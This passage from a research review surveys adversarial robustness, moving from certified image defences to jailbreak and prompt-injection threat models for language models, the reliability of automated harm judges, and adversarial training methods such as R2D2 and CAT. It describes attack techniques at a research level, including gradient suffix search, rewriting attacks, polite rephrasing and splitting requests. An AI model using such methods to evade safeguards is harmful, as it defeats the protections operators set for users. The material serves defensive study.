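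Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that getting close to that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. Their own best model took over 10^21 operations. Wu and colleagues' result is also consistent with slow returns. They raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97% by moving to a larger transformer and training it for five times as long. The 10^30 estimate is very uncertain, though, because it extrapolates over so many orders of magnitude, and a better training method could change it.

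### Altered images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the perturbation set caused some of the remaining errors. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. On average, they were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, human accuracy under these attacks would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicted.

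With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer showed what their labels said. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice. A change of 8 brightness levels per pixel is usually harmless, but when an attacker chooses it to fool a robust network, it can turn a small, blurry picture of one thing into a plausible picture of another. The set of changes that researchers had treated as safe therefore doesn't meet the requirement that every change leave the true class the same.

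Three raters from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. Even if their judgements are right, the invalid images explain only part of the shortfall. With those images removed, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for people was 96.46%.

### Randomised smoothing

All these robust accuracies were measured by running attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a certificate that no attack can invalidate. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label every copy, and returns the most common label. The noise at each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

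Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The vote then stays the same for every alteration shorter than

> R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If there are only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes for "cat", R is about 0.64.

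The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier's votes cannot differ much between them. The worst possible classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration, with all its wrong answers on the side the cloud moves towards. For that classifier, an alteration of length d reduces the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 reduces the share for "cat" from 90% to about 61% at worst. The label can change only if the share falls to one half, which requires d to reach R.

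This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks too large for other kinds of proof. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from the two probabilities alone. But the classifier needs to handle noisy pictures well, so they trained it on noisy pictures.

The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the system estimates it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and kept the chance of certifying too large a radius to 0.1% or less. Certifying each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 4σ.

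A developer who wants a larger radius has to add more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, this reduced certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which the system both gave the correct label and proved that no alteration within the radius could change that label.

| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
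| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An alteration of length 1.0 can change one pixel across the whole brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Changing all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture by 8 levels makes an alteration of length 7 or more, far beyond any radius in the table. The certificates therefore do not cover the per-pixel attacks at ε = 8/255 that CIFAR-10 researchers use. Researchers have since adapted smoothing to text, where they also have to choose what kind of alteration the certificate should cover.

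### Attacks outside the training set

An attacker can choose perturbations from a larger set than the one used in training, or from a set with a different shape. When Mądry and colleagues gradually raised the per-pixel limit of their attack on the digit network, the network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack passed the training limit of 0.3.

Measured robustness to alterations limited in other ways depends heavily on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for the same network against alterations with a straight-line (L2) length of up to 4.5. Maini and colleagues also trained a digit network against per-pixel changes, but theirs did badly against alterations limited by straight-line length. The networks and attacks differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the more favourable one may be due to a weak search for alterations that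 cause errors.

A developer can train against several kinds of change at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the trade-offs in theory and by experiment. On CIFAR-10, they combined a limit of 4 levels per pixel with a limit of 2,000 levels on the total change. Maini and colleagues caution that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so a more thorough search might lower the reported robust accuracies. Maini and colleagues also found that protecting their own digit network against more kinds of change lowered its accuracy against per-pixel changes.

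Training on more kinds of image change also does not prepare a model for a kind that nobody has thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that were not used in the models' training, including four newly invented ones. They found that existing defences gave little robustness against these attacks. A developer who then trains on them may get a better score, but the score no longer measures robustness to unforeseen attacks.

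### Whether small changes are worth defending against

Gilmer and colleagues accept research on hypothetical attackers, but they object when it claims to be about security without describing a plausible attack. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in a security context must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply, with at least a rough analysis of it. They had found no such example for imperceptible changes. Serban and colleagues add that the size of the change makes no difference to a machine, which cannot distinguish a slightly altered input from a heavily altered one.

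One reply is that a secure system must resist small changes. Carlini and colleagues defend small sets of allowed changes in a similar way, and Mądry and colleagues describe robustness against a well-defined class of attacks as a "stepping stone". The reply is correct for complete security, but few real systems are close to that. If an attacker can get past an image filter by cropping the picture, protecting the filter against invisible changes may not prevent any attacks, and the loss of ordinary accuracy could make it worse overall.

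The small-change problem is easier to defend as a test of methods. The set of allowed changes is precisely defined, so researchers can all measure the same quantity and expose false claims, as they did with seven defences in 2018 and later with MeanSparse. It is also a very easy version of the problem, with tiny pictures, ten classes and an attacker limited to the allowed changes, so a method that cannot solve it is unlikely to give a reliable guarantee in a harder setting. Success would be much weaker evidence that a method works in such a setting, because real attackers are not limited to those changes.

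### What the image setting made possible

These results depended on features of image classification that other tasks may lack. The task was always to assign each photograph one label from a short list, and the correct label usually stayed the same after the photograph was altered, so researchers could count errors without arguing about what the model should have done. Even so, the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues identified distorted the score.

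The loss was also differentiable with respect to the pixels, so the gradient showed which small changes would raise it. Thermometer encoding made the input discrete, and its developers' search then missed many successful attacks. As a result, they trained the model against the wrong inputs and overestimated its robustness. The same can happen with text, which is also discrete.

The search found strong attacks with little computation. Seven steps on a small photograph produced attacks nearly as damaging as twenty steps did, so developers could run a new search for every example throughout training. If each search had taken hours, they would have had to settle for stored or weak attacks.

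Researchers also settled on a common perturbation set, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels. They can therefore compare the 2017 figure of 45.8% with the 2024 figure of 73.71%, and outsiders can test any claim with attacks that stay within the same limit. Researchers chose this set because it was simple and roughly preserved what a picture showed, although few real attackers are restricted to it. They have not agreed on a set for natural language, even one chosen for the same reasons.

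## Why natural-language inputs resist a perturbation set

Researchers training robust image classifiers could start from a photograph and ask how an attacker might change it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that work on language models has no such starting point. They think its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for images, which researchers have not solved either.

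### No original to draw a set around

An attack on an image classifier only counts if the picture still shows what it showed before, so researchers limited attacks to a small region around the original. The safety property for a chat model is usually "never produce this content", and Rando and colleagues point out that this applies to every input. A prompt that elicits the content is a successful attack whether or not it resembles any earlier prompt. The perturbation set S(x) therefore has no natural x at its centre, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

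This also removes a check on the attacks. In image research, an attack that failed even with no limit on the changes was a sign of a faulty search. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not carry over to language models, where even unrestricted attacks often fail without a lot of manual work. When an automated attack on a chat model fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model is robust or the search is poor.

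A developer could use a forbidden request as the original input x. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreak roughly as turning a request that the model should refuse into another with the same intent that the model answers. S(x) would then contain every version of the request with the same intent, and the model should refuse them all. This seems like the right set, but there is no formula for "the same intent" as there is for "at most 8 brightness levels per pixel".

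The input sometimes matters when judging whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful by most definitions, but the user has learned nothing new. They conclude that there is no clear standard for which prompts should count as attacks.

### Synonyms and character edits

The first perturbation sets for text came from classification tasks, which do have an original. A film review is either favourable or unfavourable, and replacing its words with synonyms should not change that. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define the set as

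> S(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }

Here x′ᵢ is the word at position i of the altered text, and S(x, i) contains the original word and its permitted substitutes. The attacker may change every word at once. If each word of a 12-word sentence has 8 substitutes, there are 9 choices at each position and 9^12 variants, or about 2.8 × 10^11. The film reviews in their experiments had a median of 10^31 variants, and one had 10^271.

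Each word has up to 8 substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps opposites far apart. At test time, a language model also rules out substitutions that make the text much less likely. Jia and colleagues allow only substitutes for the original word, because the meaning can drift if an attacker replaces a word repeatedly. When they followed chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

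Even without chains, small changes of meaning can accumulate across a sentence. *SAFER* (2020) limits the number of replaced words to R, and claims only that readers are "expected" to understand all the variants in the same way. With R = 2, the 12-word sentence has 4,321 variants. The set also excludes inserting, deleting or reordering words. In the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues, 24,389 words had no neighbours, so the attacker could never change them. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still takes a word's synonyms from its nearest neighbours in embedding space and applies the set to classifiers.

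A set of character edits contains every text that an attacker can make with at most k insertions, deletions or replacements of single characters. It covers typing errors and letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. But one edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, turning "The file is now public" into "The file is not public", while an ordinary rewording needs dozens. For small k, a computer can search the whole set. If the attacker uses only lower-case letters and spaces, a 60-character sentence has about 3,200 variants at one edit and around five million at two. Beyond two edits, the developer needs shortcuts. Jia and colleagues report that researchers who had trained models against character edits had enough compute for only a fast search during training, and that a slower search still found edits that fooled the models.

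An edit that a person would barely notice can also be a large change for the model. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates eleven families of edits meant to preserve a text's meaning. The most disruptive family adds only quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the ends of the text, which shifts the position of every later token.

### Suffixes of bounded length

In another candidate set, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends up to n tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The set is easy to define, and its length limit is easy to enforce in an experiment.

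Some suffixes change what the user is asking for. Suppose a pupil types "Give me the answer to question 4" into a homework tutor that should refuse. Adding the suffix "is what my son keeps typing, so how should I reply?" turns this into a parent's question, which the tutor should answer. A model trained to refuse every input in the set would refuse the parent too. The set also excludes changes to the request itself. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that every threat model should state which part of the input the attacker may change and how many tokens. They bypassed a certified defence by also changing the request, which its threat model had kept fixed.

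The worst suffix is hard to find because tokens cannot change gradually. The gradient can be used to estimate which replacement might raise the loss, but the replacement may be too far from the original token for that estimate to hold. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. They also cite research from 2024 in which people found better attacks by hand than automated methods did.

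### Balls in embedding space

The search becomes much easier if the attacker can change the tokens' embeddings directly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a set in which every number in every token's embedding may change by at most δ. This is the pixel-bound set applied to embeddings, so developers can train language models on such sets almost as they would train image classifiers.

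The meaning of δ in terms of text is much less clear. *Bounded Reachability* needs a separate calibration to relate δ to actual edits. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) call the mismatch between such regions and the sentences they should represent the "embedding gap". They study embeddings of whole sentences and find that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a region correspond to any valid sentence. It is easier to prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a smaller region, but a smaller region contains fewer of the sentences people actually write.

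A region can also include sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues want a chatbot to recognise when a user is asking whether it is human. They had the language model Vicuna rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new question is not about whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding lies in the same region as the original, a classifier proven to treat the whole region alike must misclassify one of the two questions.

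An attacker with a copy of the parameters can give the model embeddings that lie between those of words, which a customer who can only type cannot do, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues emphasise. Such an attacker also has no reason to keep the perturbation within δ.

### Fluent text

Boreiko and colleagues propose a limit that needs no original. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and random strings of tokens usually score far higher than ordinary prose. They use a very simple model that only counts how often each token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens. For a window of eight tokens w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

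> PPL = [ 1/P(w₂|w₁) · 1/P(w₃|w₂) · … · 1/P(w₈|w₇) ]^(1/7)

where P(w₂|w₁) is the share of occurrences of w₁ that w₂ follows, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. A prompt belongs to the set if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every window. They chose this threshold to admit 99.9% of real text.

Unlike the others, this set can be enforced by an operator. A filter can reject any prompt outside the set, so an attacker who can only send prompts has to work inside it. That closes the set gap for typed messages, though it also rejects about one ordinary text in a thousand. But the set still contains a vast number of successful attacks. Without the filter, the strongest of five attack methods succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, averaged over ten models. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to pass the filter, it still succeeded on 82%. The search remained feasible because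 the attack could discard any change that took the prompt outside the set.

### Paraphrases

Developers would ideally want the set to contain every text with the same meaning as x. Casadio and colleagues give "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as two ways to ask the same thing. A classifier that detects questions about the chatbot's identity should treat them alike. But an honest chatbot has to answer yes to the first and no to the second, so whether they belong in the same set depends on the task.

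Framing makes it harder to decide which prompts count as paraphrases. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a harmless request for advice on protecting one's work from piracy, and a version that asks for the same advice on behalf of a character in a film script. People could reasonably disagree about whether the second is a paraphrase of the first. The user would get much the same information from either, but the first is a question about copying and the second is a writing assignment.

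Nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence, so a developer has to sample them, usually from another language model. *perturber* produces paraphrases, changes of register and round-trip translations this way. The developer can then find only the worst paraphrase in the sample, which may not include the phrasing an attacker will use. The sample may also contain sentences that mean something else, as in the Vicuna example.

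### Two hard cases

Suppose a user tells an office assistant, "You may share the file." Inserting "not" adds four characters, including the space, and turns the permission into a prohibition. The French translation, "Vous pouvez partager le fichier", shares no words with the original but means the same thing. If the assistant is to treat every text in S(x) alike, S(x) should exclude the first variant and include the second.

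| Candidate set | Contains the version with "not"? | Contains the French version? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitutions | No | No |
| Up to four character edits | Yes | No |
| The original plus a suffix | No | No |
| Small ball around each token's embedding | No | No |
| Low-perplexity text | Yes | Yes, if the counts cover French well |
| Paraphrases, including translations | No | Yes |
| All strings that fit the context window | Yes | Yes |

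A perturbation set should include the attacks, and the right response should be the same for every input in it. Only the set of paraphrases meets both conditions, but nobody can write that set down. The set of all strings that fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, includes every typed attack. It is useless for a particular instruction because the right response varies across the set. It does suit a property like "never produce this content", but only if a developer can search the set or prove something about all of it.

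### Why size is not the main obstacle

Image perturbation sets are larger than text ones, so size does not explain the difficulty with text. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can move up or down by as much as 8 levels, it has up to 17 possible values, which gives about 10^3780 images, compared with 10^100 suffixes of 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues could still find damaging images in seven steps, because a small step changed the loss by a roughly predictable amount.

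Large sets of text can also be manageable if they have the right structure. If a classifier gives every word a score and adds up the scores, a computer can find the worst of the 2.8 × 10^11 variants of the 12-word sentence by picking the worst of the 9 options at each position separately, which takes 108 comparisons. Jia and colleagues used a version of this idea for neural networks. For each word, they recorded the smallest and largest value that each number in its vector could take among the permitted substitutes, then calculated how far these ranges could move the final output. This gives an upper limit on the loss over every combination of substitutes, although the limit may be far above the true maximum.

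Training the model to reduce the limit kept it close to the true maximum. The best film-review classifier trained this way was provably right on all variants of 74.2% of reviews, and a search for damaging variants found none that it misclassified for 75.0%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the search took more than 3 hours. The training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

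This worked because the set gives each word its own short list of choices. Paraphrases can't be listed this way, because changing one phrase may require changes elsewhere. The set of all strings is also simple, but any token can fill any position, so the ranges would probably be too wide to prove anything useful. Nobody has found a set that is both simple enough for these methods and broad enough to contain what attackers write.

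### What reaches the model in use

So far the attacker has written a single message, but in a conversation they can read each reply before writing the next message. The inner maximisation therefore has to find the best strategy for choosing messages, not just the worst single message. A model that responds safely to each message on its own may still produce unsafe output after several turns.

Many language-model systems also accept images and audio. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warn that this exposes the model to weaknesses already known from computer vision. The pixel-bound set can be used again for images, but an attacker who can upload any picture does not have to stay close to a harmless one.

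In a prompt injection, the attacker's text may arrive in a web page, a retrieved document or a tool's output. Rando and colleagues note that researchers often cannot see the intermediate outputs when a model calls several tools, which makes it harder to improve an attack and therefore to test a defence properly. But the safety property is often clearer than for jailbreaks. For example, if the attacker wants the assistant to send an unauthorised e-mail, researchers can check whether it was sent.

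*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by Maloyan (2026), shows how far a bound based on small changes can reach. Suppose a language model has to reach a decision, such as which of two answers is better. Maloyan proves that

> V(h) ≤ 1 − R(h)

where h is the decision rule, R(h) is the expected probability that its decision survives small changes to the input, and V(h) is its vulnerability to attack. If the decision survives with probability 0.95, the vulnerability is at most 5%. The proof covers only "localized" attacks. For the others, the thesis offers a model fitted to experimental results, which is useful for estimating risk but guarantees nothing.

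A user can also split a forbidden request into innocent parts. A pupil who wants the finished answer from the homework tutor could ask about each step as if it were a separate exercise. Each reply would be acceptable on its own, so a set of bad prompts would not contain any of the questions. To rule this out, the safety property has to apply to everything the user has learned, possibly across several conversations or systems.

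### Harm as a loss function

Even with the right set of inputs, a developer would need a loss that is high exactly when the output is harmful. Researchers first searched the output for particular phrases. Most now use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues object that this is circular, because the second model itself needs a definition of harm. They add that people without expert knowledge cannot easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

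Written standards also differ. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tells human graders to look for subtle factual errors, give partial credit for helpful information, and ignore disclaimers unless they affect the content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead had people rate whether the model was willing to comply. Confident instructions that would fail in practice could therefore score low on the first standard but still count as harmful on the second.

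*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The outputs came from four open models and five kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge was right only 45% of the time about one model's answers to plain requests. The same judge was right 58% of the time about another model's answers. These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only outputs that a different judge had flagged as harmful, which left few obvious refusals, the easy cases. But researchers count the flagged outputs as successful attacks, so errors among them distort the attack success rate.

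Repeated attempts make the distortion worse. One attack in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten apparent successes. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate when measured the usual way, as the share of target behaviours with at least one flagged answer, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

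The search in robust optimisation maximises whatever the loss measures. If the loss is a judge's score, the inner maximisation will search for outputs that the judge scores as harmful, including harmless ones that it misclassifies. Harmful outputs that the judge scores as harmless will have a low loss, so training will not correct them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm did not consistently rise as the attacks were optimised, which is some evidence of this problem.

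Using several judges helps with only some errors. Maloyan attacked language models that were judging other models' answers and succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases against one of them. A committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%, since an attack that works on one model may not work on the rest. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem.

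Boreiko and colleagues observe that a perfect judge of jailbreaks would solve the jailbreak problem. An operator could run it on every answer and withhold the harmful ones, without needing a perturbation set. So a developer who assumes a perfect loss to prove a model safe has already assumed most of what the proof was meant to provide.

### Whether the text problem could be easier

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position, including that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than making an image classifier robust, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. An image classifier should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for one of a cat, while a chat model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues similarly see new opportunities for defence because a language model's outputs have meaning.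 A filter can detect a dangerous answer and block it, but it can't tell from the word "guacamole" alone that an image classifier has been attacked.

This is a good argument for checking outputs, especially when the property is precise. An operator who wants to keep a particular password secret can compare every answer with the password and ignore how the user asked. But this partly moves the difficulty from describing the inputs to describing the outputs. The model might write the password backwards or reveal it one character at a time, and there are far more ways to express dangerous knowledge. Rando and colleagues make a similar reply, citing the example of requests split into innocent parts.

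Another objection is that companies may not need a guarantee if layers of filters and monitoring make failures rare enough, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users and that average performance may have improved, but they doubt that worst-case performance has improved much. Complex, secret defences make this hard for outsiders to check.

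Perhaps the text problem only looks harder because researchers chose to study it in its full form. Pixel bounds simplified the image problem, and researchers could set similar limits for text, such as a prefix of fixed length or a bounded number of changes to a sentence. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work. Schwinn and colleagues would also simplify the outputs. They suggest testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They also propose training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so they could tell when an attack failed because its search was weak, as image researchers could.

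A defence may pass a bounded test and still fail in use. Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, and mention that politely rewording a harmful request was enough to get past most leading models at the time. People found that weakness by studying real systems, and a test limited to suffixes would not have included it. Bounded tests still seem worth having because, as with small perturbation sets for images, a defence that fails them can be ruled out.

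## Adversarial training of language models

Even without a usable perturbation set that covers real attacks, developers can train a language model on the worst inputs in a smaller set. They do this mostly in the hope that the model will also become harder to attack in ways the set doesn't cover.

### Stored attacks and attacks found during training

Some developers adversarially train a language model by fine-tuning it on a fixed set of attacks, which is not robust optimisation. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use this method against prompt injection. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, uses it in part, but also redirects the internal representations that lead to harmful answers towards a refusal.

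In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve defences they tested, including these three, with success rates above 90% against most of them. They note that training on existing attacks also failed in image recognition. Based on research with image classifiers, they say that only searching for attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, and then only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

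Searching for attacks during training does not guarantee success either. One of the twelve defences, Data Sentinel, used a detector trained with a min-max objective. But the twelve did not include the main methods that retrain a chat model this way, so the evaluation gives only indirect evidence about them.

There is some direct evidence that the search helps language models. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained two models with attacks computed against the model as it trained, then repeated the training with attacks computed in advance against the original model. They counted a harmful request as broken if at least one of seven kinds of attack, including asking directly, got the model to answer it. Using precomputed attacks raised the share of broken requests from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

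### Suffix search in the loop

R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was the first in-loop method to make a language model more robust against several kinds of attack. Its perturbation set consists of a harmful request followed by any token sequence of a fixed length. During training, it improves a suffix for each request with a few steps of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for damaging tokens. It then updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the model could otherwise refuse everything.

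The search takes a lot of computation, even though R2D2 stores partly optimised suffixes and does not renew them at every training step. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,570 passes through the network for each attack. One update of the model took them 26 minutes on a single graphics processor.

They tested the resulting model on 40 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that Mazeika and colleagues had published with R2D2. GCG failed on all 40. But the HarmBench requests are commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and rephrasing harmful requests in the same polite form also got the model to answer them.

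Common tests of usefulness can miss this problem because they leave out chat formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored it, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while the ordinary version of Zephyr-7B refused none.

### The CAT objective

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix search with a search in embedding space and called the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). The perturbation set is a small ball around each token's embedding. For their three models with 7 billion parameters, they set the ball's radius ε to between 5% and 7.5% of the typical size of an embedding.

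Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The search takes ten gradient steps from the embeddings of x to make ŷ more likely, while keeping the shift for each token within ε. This gives a total shift δ, and the developer then updates the parameters θ towards

> min over θ of E_D[ log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ) ] − E_U[ log f(v | u) ]

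Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to answer y after prompt x. E_D is the average over the harmful requests. The first term inside this average falls when the harmful answer becomes less likely under attack, and the second falls when the refusal becomes more likely. E_U, the utility term, is the average over ordinary prompts u with good answers v, and it penalises the model for losing its ability to answer ordinary prompts. The developer can give the terms different weights. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

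Suppose the attacked model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1. The part of the loss inside E_D is then ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, or about 0.7. If training changes these probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, this term falls to −6.8. Making the harmful answer another thousand times less likely would lower the term by a further 6.9, although the model would already almost never give that answer. In early experiments, this term tended to dominate the loss, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs beyond which further reductions hardly count.

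CAT also differs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises. CAT searches only for shifts that make the harmful answer likely, so it may miss another shift in the ball that makes the refusal much less likely. Even with a perfect search, a low training loss would not bound the probability of the refusal throughout the ball.

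A variant called CAPO keeps the perturbation set but changes the loss. It compares the attacked model with the original model under no attack, and aims to raise the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by a fixed factor. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly used a factor of e², or about 7.4. Because the target is finite, training puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything, and CAPO does without the utility data.

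### What embedding-space training protects against

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five models with the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts by genetic search, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the share of the 40 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after training.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
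|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The GCG column is good evidence of generalisation. A suffix adds tokens to the request, whereas the ball only lets existing tokens shift slightly, so every GCG attack lies outside the training set. The embedding attacks also seem to have caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. With attacks, it fell from 70% to 17.5%.

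They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first could stand in for the second. Judging by the significance level they give, the correlation is based on about four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Protection against rewriting was much less reliable. PAIR succeeded as often against Phi-3-Mini after CAT as before, and still succeeded on most requests against Mistral-7B. Even the good result for Zephyr-7B is doubtful, because Dékány and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 42.5% on the released CAT version of that model, compared with 10% in the original experiment. For R2D2, they measured 7.5%, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues reported 60%. Although the sample was only forty requests, chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, so the setup of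 the attack probably matters a great deal.

CAT reduced performance modestly on exam questions and more in conversation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B each lost 3.6 percentage points and the other models lost less. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies to instructions out of 10, Mistral-7B fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr-7B from 7.28 to 5.51. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless commands before training and 65% afterwards, while the other four models still answered at least 95%. CAPO worked better for Phi-3-Mini, which answered 90% of the harmless commands and resisted all three attacks completely. But the model still complied with 17.5% of the harmful requests when the prompt began with many examples of compliance.

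Another test used an attack that its inventors call "adaptive". Its success rate against Phi-3-Mini fell from 100% to zero after training with either CAT or CAPO. However, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the attack with its published commands and did not redesign it to defeat either method, so it was not adaptive in the usual sense.

The attack broke every model once the limit on the embedding shifts was removed. This suggests that the search had not got stuck, and it shows that the training does not stop an attacker who has the parameters and can feed the model arbitrary embeddings.

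### From short suffixes to long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom, but searching for them during training takes more memory and time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn to resist long suffixes by training on shorter ones, whose length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffixes only have to become twice as long.

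Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. The system reads a list of worked examples, each an input x with its answer y, and has to predict the answer for a new input. The attacker adds M further examples and may distort their inputs. The assumptions include the following:

- The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which language models relate the parts of a text to one another.
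- Every answer is an exact linear function of its input, and the inputs and the function's coefficients come from bell-shaped distributions.
- The attacker may move each of the M added inputs by a distance of at most ε, but cannot change the answers, the original examples or the new input.
- Training minimises the worst-case squared error with M fixed at M_train, in infinitely small steps from a specified kind of starting point.

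Fu and colleagues then prove an upper bound on the expected worst-case error when the attacker distorts M_test examples. The bound grows with

> √M_test / M_train

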